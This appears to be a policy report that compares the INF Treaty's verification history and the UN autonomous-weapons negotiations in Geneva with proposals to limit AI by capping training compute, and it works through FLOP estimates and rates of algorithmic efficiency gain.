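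Russia also accused the United States of three violations. One was that the US military tested its missile defences against target rockets, some of which flew about 1,000 km. The American reply was fairly strong, because the treaty allowed older rocket stages for research and these targets had never carried a warhead.

The argument over armed drones was harder to dismiss. The treaty defined a cruise missile as an unmanned, self-propelled vehicle that relies on aerodynamic lift for most of its flight, and it banned ground-launched ones that delivered weapons over the prohibited distances. Ryabkov said American drones "fully meet" this definition. American officials answered that drones, unlike cruise missiles, return and can fly again. That difference is real and probably close to what the negotiators had in mind, but the treaty's definition does not mention it.

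Russia's remaining complaint concerned the Mk-41, a launcher that fires Tomahawk cruise missiles from American warships. The United States had installed a version on land in Romania to launch defensive interceptors, and insisted that it lacked the software and equipment needed to fire a Tomahawk. Russia had no easy way to confirm that, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the treaty did not require launchers with different purposes to look different from outside.

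In October 2018 Donald Trump announced that the United States would leave the treaty. He cited the Russian missile and China, which had never joined and was building up its medium-range forces. In January 2019 Russia offered to display the 9M729 if the United States would demonstrate that the launchers in Romania could not fire cruise missiles. American officials refused, saying that nobody could tell a missile's range by looking at it, and demanded that Russia destroy the 9M729. The United States gave six months' notice on 2 February, and the treaty ended on 2 August.

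Vladimir Putin then promised not to deploy such missiles in any region unless the United States did so first. NATO governments rejected the offer because they believed Russia had already deployed the 9M729. In August 2025 Russia dropped the promise, citing American deployments that included a ground-based launcher called Typhon in the Philippines (Liang, 2025, *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium*). Typhon uses a variant of the Mk-41 and can fire Tomahawk cruise missiles. Russia was therefore right that the United States could adapt this kind of launcher for use on land, though that does not prove the launchers in Romania were ready to fire them.

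Reuters' *Russia uses missile in Ukraine that led Trump to quit nuclear treaty* (2025) reported a Ukrainian claim that Russia had fired the 9M729 missile at Ukraine 23 times since August of that year. A military source said that one had flown over 1,200 km. Reuters also examined pictures of debris marked "9M729" from a village more than 600 km from Russian territory. Russia could have improved the missile after 2019, so this evidence does not quite settle how far it could fly when the treaty was in force, but it does make the Russian account much harder to believe.

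### Would an AI treaty fail for the same reasons?

Outdated definitions did less harm to the INF Treaty than the quarrel over drones might suggest. If the American charge was correct, the 9M729 was the kind of weapon the negotiators meant to ban, and the definition covered it. The two sides could also revise details when they wanted to. In 1989 they reduced the length at which inspectors in Utah had to examine a load, from 3.68 metres to 3.25 metres, and by 2001 they had amended the inspection procedures 16 times.

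Definitions would be a bigger problem for AI. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) points out that the 1997 rules for inspecting chemical weapons still largely work, while AI capabilities change every six to 24 months. The INF rule that all missiles of a type count together would also be hard to copy. A factory makes near-identical missiles, but a developer can fine-tune one model into hundreds of variants, and negotiators would have to decide which of them counted as the same type. The INF exception for test launchers made the legality of a flight depend on what Russia planned to do with the missile afterwards. A rule that allowed civilian training runs but not military ones would have the same weakness.

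Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that people overstate the difficulty of keeping up with AI. Armed forces take years to absorb a new technology, so an agreement on how they use it need not change with every new model. This is a good argument for rules about AI in nuclear command, but it applies less well to frontier models, which could help someone attack a power grid before any army has adopted them.

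China's absence was a more serious weakness. Russia had complained about its neighbours' missiles long before Trump did, and in 2007 Russia and the United States jointly supported opening the treaty to other countries, but none joined. China would have had to destroy missiles it already possessed, and Russia and the United States had little to offer in return because they had already given theirs up.

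An AI agreement between the United States and China would leave out weaker competitors. In 2024, McNamara placed the European Union behind those two countries and Russia further back. But a country that could not build a frontier model might steal one. Other countries' missiles took about 20 years to become a serious grievance under the INF Treaty, and a copied model could undermine an AI agreement much faster.

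The INF Treaty also had no way to settle a dispute about evidence. Its Special Verification Commission consisted of the parties themselves. Either side could call a meeting, but nobody could issue a ruling or order an inspection. The commission met in 2016 and 2017, after a gap of more than a decade, and made no progress. Topychkanov, Kile and Davis observed in *US–Russian nuclear arms control and disarmament* that the accusations were hard to evaluate partly because the inspections had ended in 2001.

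Secrecy made this worse. The United States told Russia where the tests had taken place and which companies had built the missile. Coats thought that Russia kept asking for more to find out how the Americans had detected it. The War Zone's *Russia Admits Its Allegedly Treaty-Busting Cruise Missile Exists, But Denies U.S. Claims* reported that Russia suspected Washington of inventing the charge to learn about Russian missiles. Two governments arguing over a suspicious AI training run could easily end up in the same position, each withholding intelligence from the other.

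Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a neutral inspectorate for AI that would investigate automatically when monitors noticed unusual computing activity, because governments often hesitate to accuse a country with powerful friends. That might get inspectors into a building sooner, and their findings would be harder to dismiss as propaganda. But the United States did accuse Russia of violating the INF Treaty, openly and repeatedly, and it made no difference. A neutral inspectorate would still need a way to respond to a great power that rejected its findings.

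The deepest cause was probably that both governments had lost interest in the limits. In 2007 a Russian defence minister told his American counterpart that Russia wanted to leave the treaty to counter Iran, Pakistan and China. In 2017 the US Congress backed work on a new ground-launched cruise missile. Early that year Jim Mattis, the US defence secretary, said that Russia's violation gave it no significant military advantage, though by late 2018 he was calling the situation untenable. Had both governments still valued the treaty, they might have traded the Russian missile for changes to the launchers in Romania. NATO's European members wanted to save the treaty but were not parties to it.

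Support for an AI agreement could fade faster than support for the INF Treaty did. Governments might accept strict limits after a frightening accident and regret them two years later, when the banned systems looked safer or more profitable. The INF Treaty was meant to be permanent, but it allowed a party to withdraw with six months' notice.

### Twenty years of compliance

The treaty worked for about two decades. It was the first to abolish a category of weapons that both superpowers had deployed and considered vital. Earlier treaties had banned biological weapons, or weapons that nobody had yet deployed in the places concerned. The Soviet Union agreed to destroy more than twice as many missiles as the United States. Both governments praised the inspections when they ended, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *INF Treaty Inspection Regime Successfully Concluded* (2001). The treaty may also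 have slowed the Russian missile programme that led to its collapse. In December 2015 Rose Gottemoeller, a senior State Department official, argued that exposure was keeping Russia from deploying the new missile, though Russia reportedly deployed it a year later.

Two things made it easier for the treaty to succeed. First, an army can hardly rely on a missile it has never flown, and other countries can watch test flights from a distance. Second, the treaty removed a particularly threatening weapon but left both countries able to hit the same targets with other weapons. Frank Carlucci, then US defence secretary, told senators in 1988 that the Soviet Union could simply aim its long-range missiles at Europe instead.

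AI developers can test a model indoors, so the first advantage largely disappears. The second might still apply to a narrow agreement, such as a ban on one kind of armed drone when armies have other ways to do the same job. A substitute for the most capable general-purpose models would be much harder to find, and a limit that left an easy substitute might not make anyone much safer.

### The decline of verified arms control

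The INF Treaty belonged to an unusual period for arms control verification. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) examined 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 in a database at Uppsala University. Nearly 40 per cent had no oversight. Governments concluded 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s.

These figures show how often states make such agreements, but not how many of the agreements still work. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency still carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities. The INF Treaty, however, had no inspections in its last 18 years, so a treaty can have strong verification on paper long after inspections have ended.

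Wan and colleagues think that verification needs mutual trust at a time when both sides feel vulnerable. Their point about vulnerability seems easier to defend than their point about trust. An American commander at Votkinsk told a reporter that he was "paid to be skeptical", and the inspections there were set up in case the Soviet Union put a banned missile in a legal canister. But both governments wanted to get rid of the missiles.

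Unlike the INF Treaty, New START had a fixed term and allowed only one extension, of five years. It expired in February 2026 with nothing to replace it. Perry World House blames the failure to prolong it mainly on the war in Ukraine and on American worries that China's growing arsenal would leave the United States with too few weapons. The centre doubts that anyone can adapt a system designed for two superpowers to three.

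## Autonomous weapons talks at the UN convention in Geneva

Governments have discussed limits on autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). By the end of 2026 the convention's 128 parties had agreed on a description of these weapons and on some general points about how the law applies to them. They had not agreed to negotiate a treaty. Most of the governments taking part wanted to, but the CCW decides by consensus, and Russia and the United States were opposed.

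### How the convention makes law

The CCW's rules about particular weapons are mostly in its protocols, each of which covers one kind of weapon. A state that joins the convention must accept at least two protocols but can choose which. There are five, including ones on mines, blinding lasers and the unexploded shells that wars leave behind. States adopted the latest in 2003.

Work on a new protocol usually begins in a group of governmental experts. Its members are government delegations rather than independent specialists, and any party can send one. The parties give the group a mandate, which sets its task and meeting days and expires unless they renew it. The group writes a report but cannot make law. The parties consider the report at their annual meeting or at a review conference, held every five years. If they adopt a protocol, it binds only the states that accept it.

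Every step before that needs consensus. A government that opposes a protocol can object to the mandate, the group's report or the finished text, and it can hold up the agenda of the meeting meant to discuss them. Many UN bodies settle such disputes by a vote, but the CCW does not, as Løvold (2026) explained in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*. Løvold, who covers the talks for a newsletter from Lex International, an advocacy group for international law, plainly wants a treaty. He quotes Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office, who argues that consensus has "gradually shifted from an aspiration to a requirement without which action is impossible".

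A serious argument for the rule is that a veto helps keep the major military powers in the talks. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting in September 2026, the delegates of India, South Africa and South Korea all wanted to keep the subject in the CCW, largely because those powers belong to it. Supporters of a treaty now disagree mainly about whether having those powers present justifies the veto.

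### From informal meetings to a draft text

The talks began with three informal meetings of experts in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. A review conference in 2016 then set up a formal expert group. In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles that the group had drawn up. These affirmed, among other things, that the law of war applies fully to autonomous weapons and that people remain responsible for using them, since nobody can hold a machine to account. The principles had no legal force and prohibited no weapons, and the parties had not yet agreed on a definition of an autonomous weapon.

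The group continued under a series of mandates. After the next review conference, in December 2021, it met for only ten days in 2022, based on the dates in the United Nations' *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022).

The 2023 mandate was more ambitious. The parties told the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", as quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The experts could therefore draft what an agreement might contain, but not decide whether it would be a treaty. They had until the end of 2026.

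The group discussing autonomous weapons was set up in 2016, according to the United Nations' *Final report* (2025). Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, put forward a "rolling text" in 2024 and kept revising it as delegations commented. The group met formally for 30 days over three years and also held many informal consultations. The 2025 annual meeting of the parties to the convention lasted 31 minutes because delegations skipped the general debate and went straight to the final report, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*.

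Support for the text still grew. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered it a sufficient basis for negotiations. By August 2026 more than 70 countries had taken that position, 66 of them parties to the CCW, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), the main coalition campaigning for a treaty.

### The experts' report of September 2026

The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. In den Bosch called it "a monumental result" when he presented it at the preparatory meeting the following week. The report includes an agreed characterisation of lethal autonomous weapons, which the American delegate said had "long eluded" the group. It also affirms that the law of war applies, calls for human judgement and control, and lists measures to reduce risk and preserve accountability.

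Other delegates congratulated the chair but were less pleased with the outcome. Austria's delegate said that it was well below expectations and that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute. Panama's delegate regretted the loss of practical guidance on how people should exercise control. France's delegate listed technical matters still missing, such as what legal review a modified weapon needs and how far a system may change its own mission parameters. Løvold attributes most of the deletions to the United States and Russia.

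The report left the hardest decision to the parties. It recommended that the review conference in November endorse the elements "without prejudice to the result of future discussions" and decide by consensus what the group should do next. Every party could accept the report, probably because none had to give up its position on a treaty.

The governments were far apart in the speeches that followed. The Russian delegate saw no convincing arguments for new prohibitions, and argued that existing law is enough, that each state should decide for itself how people control its weapons, and that autonomous weapons might even reduce the harm war does to civilians. Russia wanted the expert group to remain "a forum for discussions". Austria's delegate rejected the case for more discussion, saying that "another deliberative mandate will not solve any outstanding issues".

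India also preferred to keep deliberating and warned against stigmatising new technology. China asked only for a "mutually acceptable mandate", which committed it to very little.

### Rival plans for the next two years

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama put forward the most demanding plan in October. They proposed 25 days of negotiation in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year (Løvold 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). The plan specified no prohibitions and would have built on the experts' elements.

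Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee at the review conference, proposed a slower version on 23 October. It provided for 15 days of negotiation in each of 2027 and 2028, with a "draft protocol" by the end (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The extra year was a concession to governments that wanted more time. But a protocol is a treaty, so Schialer was still asking Russia and the United States to accept what they most objected to.

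European governments mostly wanted negotiations but differed over how hard to press for them. Austria, Belgium and Ireland had signed the seven-state plan. Switzerland wanted a binding instrument but would consider one that mixed binding and political commitments. France said the mandate could be to negotiate an instrument, and that it would also work on something weaker if consensus required it. Britain supported preserving the consensus and did not ask for a treaty.

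According to Løvold, the United States preferred open-ended discussions to negotiations, and voluntary guidelines to a protocol. Its delegate had already told the preparatory meeting in September that the work would "almost certainly" need a multi-year mandate with more sessions each year, and perhaps subgroups on legal and technical questions. Some of this was reasonable, since the French list of gaps was long. But without a firm deadline the talks could run on for years, and voluntary guidelines would not bind anyone.

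### The Seventh Review Conference

The trouble began before the conference, when two annual meetings on existing CCW protocols, held on 12 and 13 November, ended without adopting their agendas. Russia had insisted that observer organisations speak only at the end of the day, and that the segment stop if any party complained that an observer was being political. Russia was targeting the European Union, which attends as an observer and has often used its speaking time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine. Ireland's delegate called the condition "a prospective veto" over what observers say, and the United States also objected to it.

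Russia raised the same dispute when the review conference opened on 16 November, and the first day stalled, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Once delegates turned to the substance, a clear majority backed Schialer's proposal, and about a dozen states supported a one-year deadline.

The talks that followed took place largely in private. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the fullest account, relying partly on what delegates told Løvold. By Thursday evening the operative parts of the proposal were all in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark words not yet agreed. Someone had suggested replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", and "protocol" with "instrument or instruments".

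On Friday afternoon a new draft proposed a "framework protocol". Nobody seemed able to explain the term, since the CCW is itself a framework with protocols. Supporters of a treaty made concessions through the night. The proposal changed to an instrument that would presumably be a protocol, and then to an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning, the text on the screen proposed to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were gone from the text by half past three.

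The parties finally agreed that the expert group would "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. They will decide whether it will be a binding protocol or a non-binding text only after the drafting is finished, according to Jurist, a legal news service. The experts are to recommend which it should be.

Reactions depended on what people had hoped for. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador Julien Thöni had presided over the talks, welcomed "a significant step forward" in a release that Ziegler (2026) reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. ABC News reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, spoke of a "significant achievement" but also of a glass half full or half empty. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which acts as guardian of the law of war, regretted the failure to agree on "a clear and immediate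 negotiation mandate for a legally binding instrument" (ICRC, 2026).

The Swiss have a point, because the old mandate only let the experts list the elements of an instrument, and now they are to draft the instrument itself. The word "elaborate" does not rule out a treaty either. In 2019 the UN General Assembly, at Russia's own urging, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and it adopted that convention in 2024. But that committee knew from the start that it was writing a convention. The CCW experts don't know whether their instrument will be a treaty, and any party can block them over the text, its legal form or its adoption in 2028.

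Russia did most of the visible blocking, and its head of delegation reportedly claimed to have no instructions that would allow "negotiations" of any kind. The United States may have played a larger part than was visible. It had voted against negotiations in New York three weeks earlier, and since one objection was enough to block them, it had little need to object openly while Russia was doing so.

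States that supported a treaty could also have vetoed the mandate, but they did not. Before the conference, Stop Killer Robots had urged states to reject any mandate that did not aim at a protocol, calling such a mandate "a meaningless waste of resources". Early on Saturday morning, however, the alternative was probably no mandate at all, and no government was willing to end 12 years of talks that way.

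### How large is the majority?

Supporters of a treaty cite several figures for their strength, and these do not measure the same thing.

| Number of states | What they supported |
|---|---|
| 163 | A UN resolution for CCW negotiations on "an instrument", binding or not |
| 130 | A new treaty, according to a running tally of national positions |
| 98 | A binding instrument, or at least openness to negotiating one, by a campaigners' count during the review conference |
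| More than 70 (66 of them CCW parties) | Negotiations based on the experts' rolling text |

The largest number, 163, is the count of states that voted for the resolution on 29 October in the First Committee of the General Assembly, which handles disarmament. Five states voted against it (Russia, the United States, Israel, Belarus and North Korea) and nine abstained. No other figure in the table comes from a formal vote, so nobody can dispute it. But all UN members can vote in the committee, and the CCW has only 128 parties, so at least 35 of the 163 must be outside it. The resolution also did not ask for a treaty, so a government that wanted a voluntary code could vote for it without contradicting its own position.

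The figure of 98 is closer to the real dispute because it concerns binding law. The Stop Killer Robots campaign's headline, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, makes the support sound firmer than Jurist does, which describes the 98 as either supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one. France, which preferred negotiations but would settle for less, shows how far apart those positions can be.

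Even on a cautious reading, supporters outnumber opponents many times over. But the CCW decides by consensus, so a large majority can only make it more embarrassing to refuse, and that did not seem to trouble Russia or the United States much in November.

### Leaving the forum, as with landmines and cluster munitions

Governments frustrated with the CCW have negotiated bans outside it before. In 1996 its parties tightened their rules on landmines but did not ban them. Canada then invited any willing state to negotiate a complete ban on anti-personnel mines, and governments signed the resulting treaty in Ottawa in December 1997. Ten years later Norway led a similar effort to ban cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area and leave many of them unexploded.

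Norway's initiative, the Oslo process, differed from the CCW in four ways, according to Wan and colleagues. States had to commit to the goal before they could take part, and they had a two-year deadline. They could vote, so no single government had a veto, and campaigners took part alongside diplomats. The process began in 2007 and produced a treaty in 2008 that 111 states have signed, but the United States, Russia and China have not.

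Another option is the General Assembly, which also decides by vote. In 2017 a conference convened by the Assembly voted 122 to one to adopt a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

Some supporters already want to follow these examples for autonomous weapons. A few days before the review conference, Grete Herlofson, head of the Norwegian Red Cross, urged Norway and others to prepare a "parallel process" outside the CCW. Løvold concluded after the conference that states serious about the problem would have to go elsewhere.

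But not all of the 98 states in the campaigners' count would join a breakaway group. In a September speech, South Africa argued for a clear negotiating mandate but cautioned against moving the subject out of the CCW. South Korea thought rival forums would make any rules less effective. Such a group might still be large, but it would probably be smaller than the numbers from Geneva and New York suggest.

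### Would a treaty without the main producers matter?

Wan and colleagues accept that an Oslo-style treaty would not immediately bind the largest military powers. But they argue that standards spread once they exist, and that the cluster munitions treaty has imposed "real reputational costs" on those who use the weapons.

There is some evidence that weapons treaties restrain countries that haven't joined them. The United States never joined the landmine treaty, yet its forces used almost no anti-personnel mines in the three decades after the 1991 Gulf War. Textron, the last American manufacturer of cluster munitions, stopped making them in 2016, partly because the political climate had made them hard to sell. Mines had also become less useful to an army that fights mostly abroad, so it is hard to say how much of this restraint the treaties caused.

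The opponents' behaviour is perhaps better evidence. A CCW protocol would bind Russia and the United States only if they accepted it, so they could legally have let the others go ahead and stayed out. Yet they worked hard to stop it. Presumably they expect a treaty to harm them even if they do not join, whether through criticism, pressure from allies or companies' reluctance to supply them.

The war in Ukraine is strong evidence to the contrary. Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions. The United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and anti-personnel mines a year later, although Ukraine was a party to the treaty that bans those mines. In 2025 Ukraine announced that it was suspending the treaty, which does not allow a state to withdraw during a war.

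Then states that had fully accepted the bans began to leave. Lithuania withdrew from the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025, the first country to do so. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the landmine treaty that December, followed by Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. All five border Russia, which had joined neither treaty, and all cited the threat it posed.

Five departures from the landmine treaty, which has more than 160 members, are significant because a ban matters most in countries that expect to fight, and these members had the most reason to expect it. The withdrawals fit the wider record of arms control, in which states seldom keep to limits that the other side does not share. Norway, which also borders Russia, said in 2025 that it would stay in the treaty, so a dangerous neighbour does not always lead a country to withdraw. The bans also still have active members,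 who met in Laos in 2026 to discuss cluster munitions, as Fruet (2026) noted in *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament*.

Autonomous weapons look like a harder case than landmines or cluster munitions, which were old weapons that many armies could do without. Autonomous drones are improving, and a country that fears a larger neighbour may see them as a cheap way to make up for having fewer soldiers. Stigma also depends on people knowing what happened. An unexploded cluster bomblet is easy to identify, but the wreck of a drone may not show whether a person chose its target. The timing is better in one respect, because activists believe that armies have so far used drones that strike on their own only in some places, so most armies may not yet depend on them.

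A treaty among willing states would be worth having, mainly for its effect on its members, arms companies and undecided countries. It would do little to restrain Russia, the United States or China in a war with one another, and states on Russia's border might not join.

The November mandate may also make such a treaty harder to start. The Oslo process began soon after a CCW review conference in 2006 failed to agree to negotiate a ban on cluster munitions, which helped Norway persuade other governments to negotiate elsewhere. This time the conference agreed on a mandate, so a hesitant government can say that it would rather wait for the experts to report in 2028.

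## Limiting the computation used to train a model

Diplomats in Geneva took 12 years to agree on a description of an autonomous weapon, and frontier AI would be at least as hard to define in words. Many proposals for limiting it instead restrict how much arithmetic a developer may do to train a model. This is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single operation such as an addition or a multiplication. A compute threshold is the number of FLOP above which a developer must declare a training run, get permission for it or abandon it.

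Compute appeals to treaty designers partly because inspectors can count the thousands of scarce chips that a large training run needs. Daley points out that the evidence of a run (chips, electricity, coordination) can also appear before the model is complete, and so before anyone can copy it. Al Ramiah and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, accept that compute is only a proxy for risk but favour it because regulators can measure it objectively and act early. A compute threshold also spares most of the industry. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) reports that only a few companies can manage a frontier training run, and that they do so once or twice a year.

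### How to count a training run

The usual rule of thumb for a language model is

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of one. For each token, every parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction, and in about four more when the training software works out how to adjust it. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs

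6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can in theory do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and perhaps 40 per cent of that in a real training run. At that lower rate, the run in this example would need about 6,000 chips for a month. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would need about 1,000 chips for the same time, and one of 10²⁶ FLOP about 100,000.

The formula covers only the main run, or pre-training, in which the model learns from a huge body of text. Developers then do post-training, which teaches the model to follow instructions and to reason, often by having it attempt problems and rewarding good answers. A treaty would have to specify whether to count post-training, abandoned runs and the computation used to make artificial training data. It would also need a rule about precision, because chips can work roughly twice as fast with less precise numbers,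 and a simple count gives less precise operations the same weight as more precise ones.

Rivals would also have to believe the reported total. To use the formula, an inspector needs the true numbers of parameters and tokens, which frontier developers often keep secret. Without them, the inspector has to estimate compute from the number of chips and how long they ran. Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, reviewed existing rules in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) and found that none included an independent technical way to confirm reported compute or detect when a developer had split a training run across reporting boundaries.

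### The thresholds in treaty proposals and in law

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight detailed proposals for international agreements on AI. Only four specify a threshold, and their strictest limits differ by a factor of a thousand. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose the lowest in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which believes that AI much smarter than people would probably cause human extinction. The highest limit is in both *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. The table compares these limits with the main laws now in force.

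| Proposal or law | Training FLOP | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²² | Officials must approve and monitor the run |
| | 10²⁴ (10²³ for post-training) | Ban |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | Ban, or closer scrutiny |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁵ | Licence |
| | 10²⁷ | Ban |
| Aguirre | 10²⁵ | Licence |
| | 10²⁷ | Ban |
| EU AI Act | 10²³ | Basic duties, such as technical documentation |
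| | 10²⁵ | Safety and security duties |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Public reports and incident reporting |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Duties close to California's |

The entry for Al Ramiah and colleagues is ambiguous. Koopmanschap and Barten class the limit as a prohibition, but Al Ramiah and colleagues give 10²⁵ as an example of an initial ceiling that triggers "higher scrutiny".

Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and they think setting the limit too high would be far worse than setting it too low. Their ban would cover models that were already ordinary in 2025, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which they estimate took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, at about 5 × 10²⁴. People could keep using existing models but could not train new ones at that scale. The treaty would ban training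 the 70-billion-parameter model in the example above, even though that model would fall below the EU's threshold for safety duties.

Miotti and colleagues would also limit a cluster of chips to 10¹⁹ operations a second, and Aguirre would limit it to 10²⁰. A speed limit would delay a party that tried to break out. At full speed, a cluster at Aguirre's limit would take 116 days to reach the banned total of 10²⁷ FLOP, and one at Miotti's would take more than three years.

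None of the laws in the table stops anyone from training a model. In the EU, a model trained with more than 10²³ FLOP that can generate text, speech, images or video will normally count as general-purpose, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 51*, regulators presume that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high impact capabilities" and so poses a systemic risk. Its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, protect it against theft, reduce any serious risks and report incidents. But the developer can try to show that the model is less capable than its compute suggests, and the Commission can impose the same duties on a smaller model that it considers just as capable. The Commission has been able to fine companies for breaking these rules since August 2026.

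California's threshold is ten times higher. Any developer above it must publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Those with yearly revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. New York amended its law in March 2026 to match California's closely, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Both states use the threshold from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which required developers to report large training runs until President Trump revoked it.

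### Does more training make a model more dangerous?

All these rules assume that a model trained with more computation is more capable, and that a more capable model is more dangerous. There is good evidence for the link with capability when the training method stays the same. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 test scores from 179 models into a single scale, on which GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. They then fitted the equation

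capability = *k* × ln(training FLOP) + *b*

where *k* measures how much extra computation helps and *b* measures the quality of the algorithms and data. They estimated *k* at about 0.168. Ten times as much training therefore adds about 0.39 to a model's score, a little over a third of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The estimate of *k* rests on just three families of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each, so it is rough.

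Training compute is a worse guide to a model's capability when training methods differ. GPT-5 scored well above GPT-4.5 on the same scale, but OpenAI trained it with less computation, according to *AI software progress* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Epoch AI attributes this to OpenAI's decision to concentrate on post-training a smaller model. A regulator who ranked the two models by training compute would have wrongly placed GPT-4.5 above GPT-5.

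The link between capability and danger is even weaker. Two models with the same overall score may differ greatly in how much they know about viruses or how likely they are to deceive their users, and a FLOP count does not reveal these differences. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), commissioned by the state's governor, describes a useful threshold as a compromise between what regulators care about and what they can measure. A compute threshold strongly favours what they can measure.

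### How fast a fixed threshold loses its meaning

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less training computation. Ho and colleagues found that *b* rose by 0.297 a year among leading models. Dividing that by *k* and taking the exponential gives e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, so the computation needed for a given capability fell about sixfold each year. Their range ran from no improvement to a fiftyfold reduction.

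Other estimates of algorithmic progress are no more precise. Those collected in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* are about three- or fourfold a year. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho gave a best guess of tenfold after allowing for post-training, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure was between two and fifty. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measured how quickly other developers matched a given level of performance with less computation. Its analysis gave 16 to 60 times a year, and its final estimate, which took other evidence into account, was about 20. One reader objected in the discussion below it that the detailed results ranged from little more than 1 to over 19,000, which suggests an unreliable method, but agreed that threefold was too low for this kind of catching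 up.

If efficiency improves *g*-fold each year, a capability that takes *F* operations today will take *F*/*g*ᵗ after *t* years. The table applies this to a model that needs 10²⁵ FLOP today, the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

| Efficiency gain per year | Time for required compute to halve | Time for it to fall tenfold | FLOP needed after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 7.6 months | 2.1 years | 3.7 × 10²³ |
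| 6× | 4.6 months | 1.3 years | 4.6 × 10²² |
| 10× | 3.6 months | 1 year | 1.0 × 10²² |
| 20× | 2.8 months | 9 months | 1.3 × 10²¹ |

Even at the slowest of these rates, a developer could train an equivalent model three years later with about a twenty-seventh of the computation. At a tenfold annual rate, the developer would need a thousandth, the level at which monitoring would just begin under Scher and colleagues' treaty.

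A low limit on training compute gives temporary protection. Suppose that a dangerous model would take 10²⁶ FLOP to train with today's methods and that a treaty bans runs above 10²⁴. That hundredfold margin would last about four years if training efficiency tripled every year, or two years if it rose tenfold every year. After that, someone could train the dangerous model legally. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the threshold has to come down over time. Each reduction would make the treaty harder to enforce, because more people would own enough chips to break it and a secret site could be smaller.

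These calculations may be too pessimistic about what would happen under a treaty, because researchers measured the rates while companies were still building ever larger models. Developers catch up partly by using stronger models to help train weaker ones, and partly by learning from rivals' successes what is possible. If nobody trained stronger models, both kinds of help would shrink.

A cap on training computation could also slow gains in efficiency if most of them depend on large runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that some of the most important improvements help much more in large runs. In one of its comparisons, described by Anson Ho, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design called the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. But the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸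 FLOP, and the paper extrapolates the results to runs 100,000 times larger. Ho also thinks that much of the measured progress came from improvements in data, which a cap on computation might not slow nearly as much.

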